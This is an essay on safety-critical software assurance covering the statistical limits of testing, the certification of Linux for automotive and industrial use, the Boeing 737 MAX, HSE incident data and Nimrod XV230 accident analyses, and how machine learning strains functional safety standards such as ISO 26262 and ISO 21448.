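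Prior evidence is more useful when the target is modest. Suppose a careful process justifies 90% confidence that the vessel's program has no dangerous fault, and that a faulty version would fail on one demand in 500. After 2,300 tests without a failure, the chance of a fault drops from 10% to about 0.1%. But if the possible fault causes a failure only once in a million demands, a faulty program would pass the same tests 99.8% of the time, and the chance of a fault stays near 10%. That hardly matters for the vessel, because one failure in a million demands is well within the target. The same fault would matter a great deal in an aircraft's flight controls, where the judgement depends almost entirely on the prior evidence.

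A small doubt about whether a program meets its safety limit can account for most of its expected failure rate. If an expert is 99% sure that a program meets the limit of 10⁻⁹ failures an hour, but sees a 1% chance that it fails once in 100,000 hours, the expected failure rate is about 10⁻⁷ an hour, 100 times the limit. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues regard such doubt as inevitable and expect expert judgement to remain important.

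Some engineers took these results as a defence of compliance, arguing that if nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, DO-178B was right not to require a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reject this reading. They think that if the evidence falls short of the requirement, people should say so and either accept the risk openly or not deploy the system. They also deny having set a universal limit such as 10⁻⁴. Since 1993, faster computers have made much more simulated testing practical, and doubts about the test equipment and how results are checked have become more important. Requirements have also become stricter. The protection system for Britain's proposed EPR reactors may fail on no more than one demand in a billion, against one in 10 million for the older Sizewell B.

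I think their position is right. The limits of testing weaken any claim to know that a system meets 10⁻⁹, including one inferred from compliance.

 

### Linux and its billions of hours

Linux is a natural test of whether experience can substitute for compliance. The developers of its kernel, the core program that allocates a computer's processor, memory and other hardware, did not follow a safety standard, yet the kernel runs on billions of devices. A billion devices accumulate 4.6 billion hours in less than five hours, so by simple counting Linux would pass aviation's test in that time.

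Ladkin and Littlewood discuss a customer who offers 100 million failure-free hours of an operating system as evidence for SIL 3. They object that nobody can show that future use will match this record. One statistical "run" of an operating system is everything that happens between start-up and shut-down, including every input and its timing, and such a sequence almost never occurs twice. A run of Linux is also not strictly independent of the one before, because Linux leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up to help generate random numbers.

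Taken literally, the requirement that inputs be identical would also rule out the vessel's tests, because nobody knows the exact mix of future pressure rises. But an engineer can describe a pressure rise with a few numbers and compare them with plant records, which nobody can do for everything a car's operating system receives.

Even supporters of Linux in safety systems accept much of this. Nicholas Mc Guire worked on the subject for OSADL, an organisation that promotes open-source software in industry, and wrote in an early paper, *Linux for Safety Critical Systems in IEC 61508 Context*, that operating experience alone would not justify even SIL 1. *Code, Compliance, and Confusion* (Ahmann, 2026) explains that "proven in use" in ISO 26262 means evidence about the same item in a comparable safety role. Popularity doesn't count as such evidence, and Linux systems differ in version, settings,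 drivers and hardware.

Wide use still helps developers find and remove common faults. A fault that occurs once in a million hours on one machine would occur about 1,000 times an hour across a billion machines, and developers would probably hear of it quickly if users recognised it as a fault. But wide use doesn't give a failure rate for one particular car.

### Attempts to certify it

The idea of certifying Linux is more than 20 years old. According to Sherwood, a 2002 study by Faulkner found ordinary Linux broadly acceptable for SIL 1 and SIL 2, and recommended a project to take it to SIL 3. In 2014 OSADL started SIL2LinuxMP, which aimed at SIL 2 and whose sponsors included BMW and Intel. After three years its leaders reported that certification was "in reach", but they had not achieved it.

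IEC 61508 offers three routes for existing software: show that the developers complied with the standard, show that the software is proven in use, or assess software whose developers did not comply. The SIL2LinuxMP project took the third route. Dewi Daniels considered this a sensible choice and asked why the project had failed. Sherwood replied that he knew some of the reasons but that it was not his story to tell.

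ELISA (Enabling Linux in Safety Applications) is a Linux Foundation project in which companies work on shared methods. A Red Hat article on the ELISA site criticises ISO 26262 for lacking support for existing complex systems, and describes work on a supplement, ISO PAS 8926, to fill the gap. In August 2024 Sherwood knew of no concrete findings from ELISA, though Red Hat had been developing its own certification method openly within the project.

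In 2021, Imanol Allende, Mc Guire and colleagues tried to measure what testing had missed in an example emergency braking system running on Linux. The kernel has too many possible paths through its code to test them all, so they estimated how likely the system was to take one that the tests had never exercised.

Good–Turing estimation, which biologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed, can also estimate the chance that the next test run will take a new path. If many paths have been seen only once, many more probably remain unseen. In its basic form, the method divides the number of paths seen exactly once by the number of runs. If 10,000 runs include three such paths, the chance that the next run takes a new path is about 3 in 10,000.

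Sherwood reports a probability of software-related failure of 1.42 × 10⁻⁴ for the braking system. Allende and colleagues said that the standards give no reference value for judging whether such a figure is tolerable, and they wanted certification authorities to discuss one. The standards lack this value because their writers chose to set numerical limits only for hardware failures.

Even with a reference value, the chance of taking an untested path is not the same as the chance of failure, because an untested path may work and a tested path may fail with different data. The figure also needs a time scale. If it applied to each run of a program that runs ten times a second, the car's software would take an untested path about every 12 minutes.

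### The argument over determinism

Sherwood, the chairman of Codethink, set out this history on the System Safety mailing list in August 2024. On a processor with several cores, the path that software takes depends on the system's load and configuration. The same test can therefore behave differently on different days, and no amount of coverage can represent everything the software might do. Sherwood argued that the coverage targets in IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 rest on the false premise that software should be deterministic, and that they waste effort and discourage the use of good open-source software. Sherwood said engineers should instead measure confidence statistically, as they do for mechanical parts.

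Daniels replied that Linux needs more verification, not less, if it is as complicated as Sherwood says. Daniels saw no way to apply statistics to something as complex as an operating system, and couldn't see why a team should find the lower levels of the standards so hard to meet. Sherwood answered that kernel developers test every release extensively but care little about measuring coverage.

The next day Daniels added that the tests have never run the code outside the coverage report. Sherwood countered that billions of devices run it daily. A list member who signed as steve replied with the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL. It entered the code in 2012, and defenders apparently didn't discover it until 2014 because normal use never triggered it. Daniels also reported Ladkin's view that statistical confidence in an operating system is a "pipe dream".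 Sherwood disagreed with both of them.

Sherwood is right that coverage cannot capture the behaviour of such a system. But a coverage target requires the tests to run each part of the code at least once, whether or not the system is deterministic. If results can vary from run to run, that is a reason to run the tests more often. The claim about the standards is also too sweeping, since IEC 61508 has an annex on statistical evaluation, although Ladkin and Littlewood find it sparse and sometimes misleading.

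Sherwood's alternative would require a lot of testing. By the testing formula, a company with 1,000 test machines would have to run them for more than five years without a failure to support a limit of 10⁻⁷ failures an hour. Sherwood wants to establish confidence in each release separately, but kernel developers publish several releases a year. Statistics could still support a weaker claim about Linux, which would be enough if another part of the system reduced the risk to the required level.

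### What assessors have accepted

When Sherwood wrote, no one had found a generally accepted way to certify a Linux-based system. Nine months later, Sherwood (2025), in *It's raining Linux certifications*, drew the list's attention to a certificate for Red Hat. Three companies now have favourable results from independent assessors:

| Product | Assessor | Result | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elektrobit's EB corbos Linux for Safety Applications | TÜV Nord | Positive technical assessment, March 2024 | ASIL B, SIL 2 |
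| Codethink's CTRL OS | exida | Baseline safety assessment, April 2025 | SIL 3, ASIL D |
| Red Hat In-Vehicle Operating System | exida | Certificate, May 2025 | ASIL B |

Each of these results concerns a platform on which a carmaker or plant builder can run safety functions, not a particular function such as braking. The carmaker or plant builder still has to show that the complete system is safe. In their public accounts, the companies do not base the case for safety on the billions of hours that Linux has run elsewhere.

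Elektrobit relies on the architecture of its Linux product for safety. *Linux for Safety Applications*, by emlix, which helped develop the product, describes a separate safety monitor that supervises the kernel. Elektrobit's *EB corbos Linux for automotive* calls this monitor a hypervisor-based extension. A hypervisor is a layer of software that runs beneath the operating system and controls what it may do. Elektrobit argues that isolating Linux in this way is better than trying to make the Linux developers' process fit a standard afterwards.

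This leaves a smaller part of the system to be proven safe, much as the National Research Council recommended. The monitor must detect the kernel errors that matter, and the car needs a safe way to respond. Stopping may be safe for a display but not for steering at speed. Ahmann, who describes similar "watchdog" designs as widespread, advises buyers to check where the safety function is located and to demand proof that the watchdog works. Elektrobit (2026) announced in February that Mobileye would use the product in its self-driving system, and still described the TÜV Nord result as a positive technical assessment.

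Codethink built its case on what is now the Eclipse Trustable Software Framework, which it released as open source in February 2025. Codethink lists six tenets and maps each to objectives in IEC 61508 and ISO 26262:

- **Provenance:** where the software and its parts came from.
- **Construction:** how the team builds it.
- **Changes:** how the team handles updates.
- **Expectations:** what the software should do.
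- **Results:** what the tests found.
- **Confidence:** how far the evidence supports the claims.

The first three mostly call for process evidence, and the others lean towards product evidence. The framework is therefore less of a break with standards than the mailing-list argument might suggest. Codethink said in May 2025 that it was "not just chasing certificates", but it had exida assess CTRL OS against IEC 61508. In October 2025 it announced that exida had also assessed the framework. The framework's assessment supports the method but provides little evidence about any one release, which still needs sound expectations and good results of its own.

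Red Hat worked up to its certificate in stages. exida certified the Linux mathematics library in June 2024 (Red Hat, 2024) and, in January 2025, the system's ability to run ASIL B programs beside ordinary ones on the same chip. For the January certification, Red Hat had to show "freedom from interference", meaning that a fault in the navigation display, say, cannot disturb a safety function. The May certificate covered the operating system as an element out of context, first on a Renesas chip. Red Hat gives customers a list of assumptions they must respect.

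Shape of Code's *A safety-critical certification of the Linux kernel* (2025), a post by a software engineer who read the assessment, reports that Red Hat used the Linux manual pages in place of the missing specification, extracted requirements from them and wrote tests for each. The company apparently had yet to trace the requirements through to the code. The blogger roughly estimates that one test of correct use and one of incorrect use for each of about 2,000 functions and 10,000 options would take 24,000 test files, not counting tests of combinations.

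Manual pages are a useful basis for testing because they record what somebody intended a program to do, while the source code shows only what it does. A test can therefore reveal a difference between the two. But the pages describe a general-purpose system and were written without a car's hazards in mind, so the carmaker has to supply knowledge of those hazards.

Red Hat says it developed its "novel approach" with exida, which then issued the certificate. Elektrobit, a competitor, has warned about assessors who become too involved in preparing the evidence. Agreeing on a method is different from writing the evidence, but a buyer still has good reason to read the assessment report as well as the certificate.

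Keeping the certificate up to date may be harder than getting it. According to Red Hat's *Functional safety and continuous certification on Linux*, a functional safety certificate normally applies to one software configuration on specific hardware. Even a small change can take most of a year to recertify, and a security flaw may need fixing sooner. Red Hat wants to make certification part of the ordinary update process, and acknowledges that this may require changing how ISO 26262 certification works.

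Carmakers are already committing to the system. Nissan chose it in May 2026 for its next central vehicle computer. But in another announcement that year, Red Hat still referred to when "platform certification completes", and planned a joint product with the toolmaker Ferrous Systems for the second half of 2027, alongside safety-certified releases. This suggests that the version developers were using at the time did not yet have its own certificate.

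## What accidents show about each approach

Companies rarely publish the records behind a certificate, but after a serious accident investigators can demand them. The US House committee that investigated the Boeing 737 MAX received about 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. Such records can show who knew what about a system before it failed, and whether its builders had met the applicable standard.

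### How MCAS worked

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in under five months, killing all 346 people on board. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after take-off, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. The fullest account of the software involved is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

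The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, which changed how the aircraft handled when it flew nose-high and close to a stall. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make it handle like the older model. MCAS used a sensor reading of the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. When the reading exceeded a set threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down.

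In its first design, MCAS acted only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found poor handling near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing allowed MCAS to act at those speeds too and to move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS would push the nose down and keep doing so unless the pilots knew how to stop it.

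This happened on both flights, with MCAS activating more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one. The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on a flight the day before, when a third pilot in the spare cockpit seat recognised what was happening and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain's log entry didn't mention the cut-out switches, so the next crew never learned what had worked.

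Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the KC-46, a refuelling tanker for the US Air Force. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation. Pilots could override it by pulling back on the stick.

### What people at Boeing knew

Boeing assumed that pilots would treat an unwanted MCAS movement as a runaway stabiliser, a familiar emergency, and deal with it within four seconds, as FAA guidance presumes. In November 2012 Boeing tried this in a simulator with two test pilots. One, helped by good teamwork, reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic".

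Two pilots are too few to establish a rate, but finding a slow one was still informative. If only one pilot in 100 reacted slowly, a test of two would include a slow one just 2% of the time. To support a limit of one in 100 with 95% confidence, Boeing would have had to test about 300 pilots without finding a slow one.

The engineer who reported the test asked whether Boeing should rate the failure as catastrophic, since some pilots might not recognise it quickly enough. Boeing kept the lower rating of "hazardous", reasoning that pilots would be trained and would work as a team. It later got the FAA's permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

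The committee's records contain several other cases in which somebody at Boeing had information that others needed:

| Date | What someone at Boeing knew | Who lacked the information |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react | The FAA, airlines, pilots and Boeing's chief project engineer |
| December 2015 | MCAS might be vulnerable to one faulty sensor | The chief project engineer, who didn't know that it used only one |
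| March 2016 | MCAS could now act at lower speeds | The FAA official who agreed, the same day, to delete it from the manual |
| June 2016 | A pilot could "fight the MCAS input" and end up badly out of trim | Readers of the formal certification records, which left this discussion out |
| August 2017 | A warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft | Airlines, until after the first crash |

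Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved MCAS. He told the committee's staff that at the time he did not know that it relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had been slow to respond.

Boeing's engineers asked the right questions. In June 2016 one of them asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was wrong, much as an STPA analyst would. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. This was false, but the claim stayed in an email. If Boeing had put it in a safety case, with a test as evidence, a reviewer could have found the mistake by feeding the software a false reading. Participants in a meeting a week later also discussed false readings and decided that these gave no reason for a redesign.

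### Was the MAX a compliant aircraft?

After the first crash, Boeing reviewed its own certification work and told the FAA about several gaps. It had identified a false reading from one sensor as a possible failure but had not analysed it. It had finished analysing single and multiple failures before it redesigned MCAS and had not repeated the analysis. Boeing concluded that neither gap was a "process violation or non-compliance". A draft FAA review in early 2019 also found no non-compliance.

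The House committee's report, written by staff of the Democratic majority, argues against both Boeing and the FAA that if a "compliant airplane" can crash twice in less than five months, the regulatory system is "fundamentally flawed". A rival reading is that the requirements were sound, but Boeing applied them to wrong assumptions and withheld information, and the FAA had delegated too much of the checking to notice. Each reading is better supported on some points.

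The committee's report supports the rival reading of the single sensor. It quotes FAA guidance, from a document on smaller aircraft, that the failure of one part should never cause a catastrophe. Because Boeing rated an MCAS failure as less than catastrophic, the design did not have to include a second sensor. Setting an integrity level too low likewise allows a design to omit safeguards it needs.

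The evidence on cockpit warnings supports the same conclusion. A failed sensor also made the control column shake and produced false airspeed and altitude readings, so the emergency didn't look like an ordinary runaway stabiliser. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States, found that Boeing had never tested how pilots would respond to all these alerts at once. It noted that federal regulations already require the analysis to consider the crew's warning cues. The rule seems adequate on this point, but it is doubtful that Boeing met it.

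The four-second assumption supports the committee's view. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an outside panel that examined the certification, found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on reaction times, and found that pilots in real accidents may take much longer to react. A manufacturer could therefore follow the guidance and still be wrong, although Boeing also had a warning from its own simulator result.

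The MCAS redesign is harder to judge. If no rule required Boeing to repeat its failure analysis after making MCAS more powerful, then the rules were inadequate. But the Joint Authorities panel also found that Boeing had not updated some certification documents to cover MCAS operating at lower speeds, and Teal told the committee's staff that such a change would require updating the certification plans. Boeing says it told the FAA about the change many times and that FAA staff saw the new version in flight tests.

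Boeing's handling of information mostly supports the rival reading. In 2013 its employees planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing function, because calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA approved the plan. The Joint Authorities panel thought that FAA engineers who fully understood MCAS would probably have required a special paper on it, and that the paper would probably have exposed the danger. None of the 88 such papers for the MAX was about MCAS. So a stricter procedure existed, and Boeing's description helped keep MCAS out of it. The slow simulator test is different because, according to the committee, no specific rule required Boeing to report it.

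The FAA's delegation of certification work to Boeing gives some support to both readings. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans. It at first kept approval of the two main safety analyses covering MCAS, but delegated that too in the last few months before it certified the aircraft in March 2017. The delegation may explain how the FAA missed mistakes in applying sound technical rules. But the regulatory system allowed the delegation, so the failure of delegation is also a failure of that system.

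Even calling the MAX a "compliant airplane" is doubtful. The design the FAA had approved included a warning that the sensors disagreed, so the warning had to work on every MAX, as the agency's acting head told the committee. More than 80% of them lacked a working warning, and the committee says these aircraft did not conform to their type certificate. The MAX therefore doesn't show as clearly as the phrase suggests that a fully compliant system can be dangerous. It shows much more clearly that a manufacturer and a regulator can both call a system compliant when the people approving it don't know how it behaves. When asked whether the MAX was safe because Boeing had followed the process, Teal replied that "it has been determined as safe" and that this was the process.

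### Thirty-four control system failures

A single accident, however well investigated, can't show which mistakes are most common. In *Out of control* (2003), a booklet on why control systems fail, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) looked for a pattern across incidents. The analysis is unchanged from the first edition of 1995. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, the booklet covers 34 incidents and gives each a primary cause. The incident counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

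| Where the primary cause arose | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Specification and design together account for about three-fifths of the failures, so most of these systems were defective before anyone installed them.

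A wrong specification is dangerous because most later checks use it as their reference. O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, from the book *What Went Wrong?*, describes a site that used its ordinary water supply for firefighting. A low-pressure alarm was supposed to alert staff to switch to another source. When someone shut off the supply by mistake, the water trapped in the pipe stayed under pressure, so the alarm did not sound.

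Suppose this alarm had been fully checked against the specification "sound when pressure is low". A design reviewer would confirm that it had a pressure sensor and the right threshold. A tester, the installer and, every year, the maintenance technician would each lower the pressure and hear the alarm. All of them would correctly record a pass. To find the mistake, one of them would have to remember that the site needed to know whether water was available, and then test the alarm with the supply valve closed.

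Similarly, when a test pilot found that MCAS was cancelling his corrections in a low-speed manoeuvre, attendees at a Boeing meeting decided to adjust its trigger point but recorded "no real requirement violation".

Critics of compliance can use the 44% to argue that engineers most need to know what the system is for and how its surroundings behave. But the second-largest group, seven failures caused by changes after commissioning, supports the case for compliance, because standards address such changes with routine procedures such as recording every change, analysing its effects and repeating the tests. The redesign of MCAS also needed procedures of this kind, although it came before the aircraft entered service.

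The figures can't show whether compliance with IEC 61508 prevents accidents, because all the incidents happened before its publication in 1998. *Learning from incidents* (2002) reports that HSE intended to produce a successor that would cover more incidents and use the standard's framework. SOE's *Safety first*, a trade article, mentions a later HSE analysis of 100 serious incidents and warns that IEC 61508 "is not enough". It describes an engineer who opened an interlocked gate and entered a machine, which restarted because the interlock had failed. The article adds that companies do not always check interlocks periodically. A better specification would not have helped if the interlock had simply worn out.

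Thirty-four incidents are also a small sample. Even if HSE had drawn them at random, the true share of specification failures could be from about 30% to 60%. Choosing one primary cause per incident also takes judgement. An analyst could classify the Lion Air crash under specification, because MCAS relied on one sensor, or under maintenance, because a mechanic had fitted a miscalibrated sensor the day before the crash.

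### Nimrod and the safety case that missed the fire

Critics of compliance often recommend safety cases, which Britain's armed forces have had to produce since 2002. On 2 September 2006 the RAF patrol aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in flight, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a bay that contained an extremely hot pipe and had no fire suppression system. The accident tests the safety case as a method, because a careful one should have found this danger, although the danger lay in the aircraft's fuel and hot-air pipes and so was not a failure of functional safety.

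The government asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints its executive summary, which traces the danger to design changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the first two phases of the safety case, a Ministry of Defence project team completed the third, and the company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

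The fire hazard was listed as H73. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. The company did not tell its customer how much work remained. The project team then wrongly rated H73 as "Tolerable", and QinetiQ signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports. The engineers and aircrew at the Nimrods' base had no part in writing the safety case, and few had heard of it.

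This case does not clearly support either side. The safety case existed and had the required signatures, but nobody had done the thinking it was supposed to record. However, QinetiQ's approval also breached the relevant regulations and standards, and the project team did not follow its own safety management plan. A defender of compliance can fairly argue that following two simple requirements, to read a report before signing it and to classify every hazard before approval, might well have saved the aircraft. An outside auditor could have checked both without knowing anything about fuel systems.

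Those involved also misjudged the Nimrod from field experience, assuming it was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. However, the most likely source of the fuel was overflow during air-to-air refuelling, and the permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989, so the earlier years provided no evidence about that equipment. The RAF had also begun using the ageing fleet more heavily. Ladkin and Littlewood's objection to operating records applies here, because the fleet's past use did not match its later use.

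Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, lists a dozen faults in military safety cases. Some writers were only trying to satisfy a regulation. Outside consultants produced long documents about aircraft they might never have seen, and auditors checked the process without asking whether the argument was sound. He also objects that the writers set out to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of looking for reasons it might not be.

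The problems seen in the Nimrod case had also appeared on the railways. After the Ladbroke Grove train crash, a former railway inspector told the public inquiry that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether a safety case was adequate. Tim Kelly of the York group, which promotes safety cases, has said that the biggest trap is believing the aim is to produce a document. Requiring a written argument therefore doesn't ensure that anyone has tried to refute it.

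Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable". He recommended keeping them but making them shorter, writing them in-house and giving front-line crews and maintainers a major role. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", to stop writers from assuming safety from the start. According to another of his speeches, the Judiciary of England and Wales' *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, the government accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations, but this does not show that they worked.

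### The accidents that did not happen

Public inquiries examine only systems that have failed, so their reports can make compliance look less useful than it is. Suppose 900 of 1,000 systems comply with a standard, and 1% of the compliant systems and 5% of the other 100 have a serious accident. Investigators will examine 14 accidents, 9 of them in compliant systems. Someone who read only the accident reports would see that nearly two-thirds of the accidents involved compliant systems and might conclude that compliance was useless, even though compliant systems had one-fifth the risk of the others.

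The same gap affects evidence about engineering knowledge. There is no accident to report when a team understands its system well enough to remove a hazard, or when an assessor rejects a bad program, as happened with one supplier to the C-130J. To compare the approaches fairly, researchers would need to know how many systems each had produced and how long those systems had run. Civil aviation's record under DO-178 provides some of this information, but other protections also contributed to that record.

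Selection also distorts the HSE percentages. If reviews and tests remove most programming mistakes before delivery, those mistakes will cause few incidents. If a manager cut checking in design and implementation because only 15% of incidents arose there, that share might rise.

### Judging decisions after the outcome is known

After an accident, the earlier warnings look obvious. The House committee calls Boeing's mistakes "blatantly obvious", and HSE says its cases involve "obvious defects". The Nimrod project team leader told the inquest that, with the knowledge they had now, the aircraft would not have passed as safe, according to a BBC report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*.

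One way to reduce this bias is to ask whether the information available before the accident was already enough to justify action. In two cases it plainly was, even for someone who did not foresee a crash. A test pilot had found an MCAS failure "catastrophic" almost six years before the first crash, and Boeing repeated the finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. Hazard H73 was listed as unfinished before the Nimrod caught fire.

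The engineer's question of December 2015 about the single sensor is less conclusive. Engineers on a new airliner ask many questions, and the committee, which calls this one "remarkably prophetic", had reason to quote those that turned out to matter. Judging how unusual the question was would require comparing it with engineers' emails about aircraft that never crashed.

Criticism of the decisions made before the second MAX crash is harder to dismiss as hindsight, because Boeing and the FAA already knew about the danger. Within two weeks of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had sent airlines a technical description of MCAS, and the FAA had issued an emergency directive telling pilots to use the runaway stabiliser procedure. The directive left out MCAS because the FAA thought an unfamiliar name might confuse pilots. On 27 November a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that a software fix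 might take about six weeks.

The MAX kept flying in the meantime, on the assumption that pilots would cope. The Ethiopian aircraft crashed 15 weeks after that meeting, and the FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after every other aviation authority had done so. The people who by then understood the hazard still misjudged its urgency, which counts against any version of the knowledge view in which understanding a hazard is enough.

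## What changes when the system contains machine learning

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing could tell airlines what MCAS did, because its engineers had written the rules that MCAS followed. Nobody writes the rules for a component built by machine learning. To make a pedestrian detector for a car, developers start with a neural network, a calculation with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. They feed it photographs in which people have marked every pedestrian, and a training program adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the marks well enough. The developers then freeze the weights and install the network in the car.

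A machine learning component causes problems for both sides of the dispute. Most of the measures that standards prescribe for software assume a specification and readable code. Engineers who rely on knowledge of behaviour expect to explain from the design what a system will do, but nobody can reliably explain what a neural network will do with a photograph it has never processed.

### Photographs in place of a specification

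Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) argue in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that pedestrian recognition can't be completely specified. Developers can easily write "identify pedestrians" and trace that requirement to a hazard, but any more detailed list of rules about shape, size and movement will leave somebody out, such as a person in a wheelchair. Salay and colleagues suggest that people learn such categories partly from examples, so machine learning may be the only practical way to build the function. Partial rules are still useful. For example, if no pedestrian is taller than 9 feet, the car can reject any pedestrian detection above that height.

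The marked photographs therefore serve as a specification. They are always incomplete, and they may include few dangerous situations because these are rare on the road. The gaps are also harder to notice than in a written specification. A reviewer of the vessel's requirements could see that the entry for invalid readings was blank, but nothing in a collection of a million photographs shows that wheelchairs are missing.

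The developers know every weight in the network but can learn little from them. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) point out in *What's Really Different with AI?* that the largest models have trillions of interacting values, and that a slight change in the input can change the output significantly. Training is also unstable, so developers who retrain on the same photographs may get a network with a very different internal structure. What they learned about the inside of the old network may not apply to the new one.

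Machine learning also blurs the distinction between random and systematic failures. A trained network normally gives the same answer for exactly the same picture, so a missed pedestrian is a systematic failure. Yet developers describe a pedestrian detector by its error rate, as they would a valve that wears out. The committees left systematic failures out of the probability calculation on the grounds that a redesign removes them for good. That reason is weaker here, because an engineer who finds that a detector misses wheelchair users will usually add photographs of them and train it again, which may not work.

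The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), warns that retraining a model with data added to reduce one risk can disturb the measures against others. Developers of ordinary software usually design such measures to be separate so that they can check each one by itself.

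### Which software measures still work

Salay and colleagues went through the software part of the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, which lists 75 techniques. Of these, 34 apply to individual units of software, and the researchers judged whether each would work on a machine-learning component. About 40% did not apply at all. The rest applied either directly or after some adaptation, but most of the highly recommended techniques that carried over directly belonged to the lower ASILs. These examples show the range, with the pedestrian cases added for illustration:

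| Measure | Purpose in ordinary code | Use on a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| No variable name with two uses | Keeps readers of the code from confusing two things | None, because weights have no such names |
| Walk-through | Colleagues follow the program's steps and look for mistakes | Needs adapting, because people can't follow the steps |
| Boundary-value tests | Try inputs at the edge of the permitted range | Works, for instance at the greatest distance or in the dimmest light |
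| Error guessing | Testers try inputs that they expect to cause trouble | Works, for instance with a person half hidden by an umbrella |
| Fault injection | Shows how the program copes with damage | Works, for instance by changing weights at random |

Most of the measures that still apply to machine learning treat the component as a black box. Some also depend heavily on what the tester knows. For instance, predicting what will confuse a detector takes experience with streets, cameras and earlier detectors.

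Structural coverage loses much of its value. TR 5469, which goes through the software tables of IEC 61508 in a similar way, accepts that developers can measure coverage, including MC/DC, on the code that describes a network, but notes that the result is less informative than for ordinary code. A typical network has no branching statements and runs the same multiplications and additions on every picture. One photograph of an empty road could therefore exercise every line, giving full coverage without testing the detector on a pedestrian. MC/DC requires almost no extra tests, because it concerns decisions and the code contains hardly any.

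Coding rules remain useful for the software libraries that run the network, though TR 5469 describes them as very difficult to apply to the network itself. Version control and change analysis still apply in full, and they become more important because an engineer who wants to know what a test result refers to must now identify the photographs and their markings as well as the weights and the code.

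Salay and colleagues proposed that ISO 26262 state the purpose of each measure instead of its details. The rule about variable names, for example, would become a requirement to use accepted techniques for making the implementation clearer. The standard would then no longer exclude machine learning just because its writers had ordinary programming in mind. But assessors would have more to judge, because checking whether a technique has the intended effect is harder than checking which technique was used.

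They also advised against networks that turn raw camera images directly into steering commands. Such a system has no separate pedestrian detector for engineers to test, and its internal divisions, if any, can change each time developers retrain it.

### What the newer standards ask for

ISO 26262 still concentrates on malfunctions in its 2018 edition. Standards bodies have dealt with the gap mostly through separate documents, which differ in how far they prescribe measures:

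| Document | Stage | What it mainly asks for |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Published in 2022 | Analysis and testing of hazards that occur without a malfunction |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in January 2024 | Nothing binding; it classifies uses of AI and suggests measures |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First edition, December 2024 | A safety argument for the particular AI system, supported by a set life cycle |
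| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Draft of Part 3 out for comment until April 2026 | Requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards |

Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian because the sun is low. No component has broken and the code has run as written, so there may be no malfunction for ISO 26262 to address. ISO 21448 covers this kind of harm as a problem with the "safety of the intended functionality". It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as when drivers trust a capable assistance system so much that they stop watching the road. Salay and colleagues had wanted ISO 26262 to widen its definition of a hazard to include this kind of behaviour.

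*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers apply ISO 21448. Developers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, then decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. One possible criterion is that the car must be at least as safe as a competent human driver, which they turn into measurable targets for simulations, track tests and road tests. This requires evidence about how a particular function behaves in its surroundings, so a list of completed activities would not be enough.

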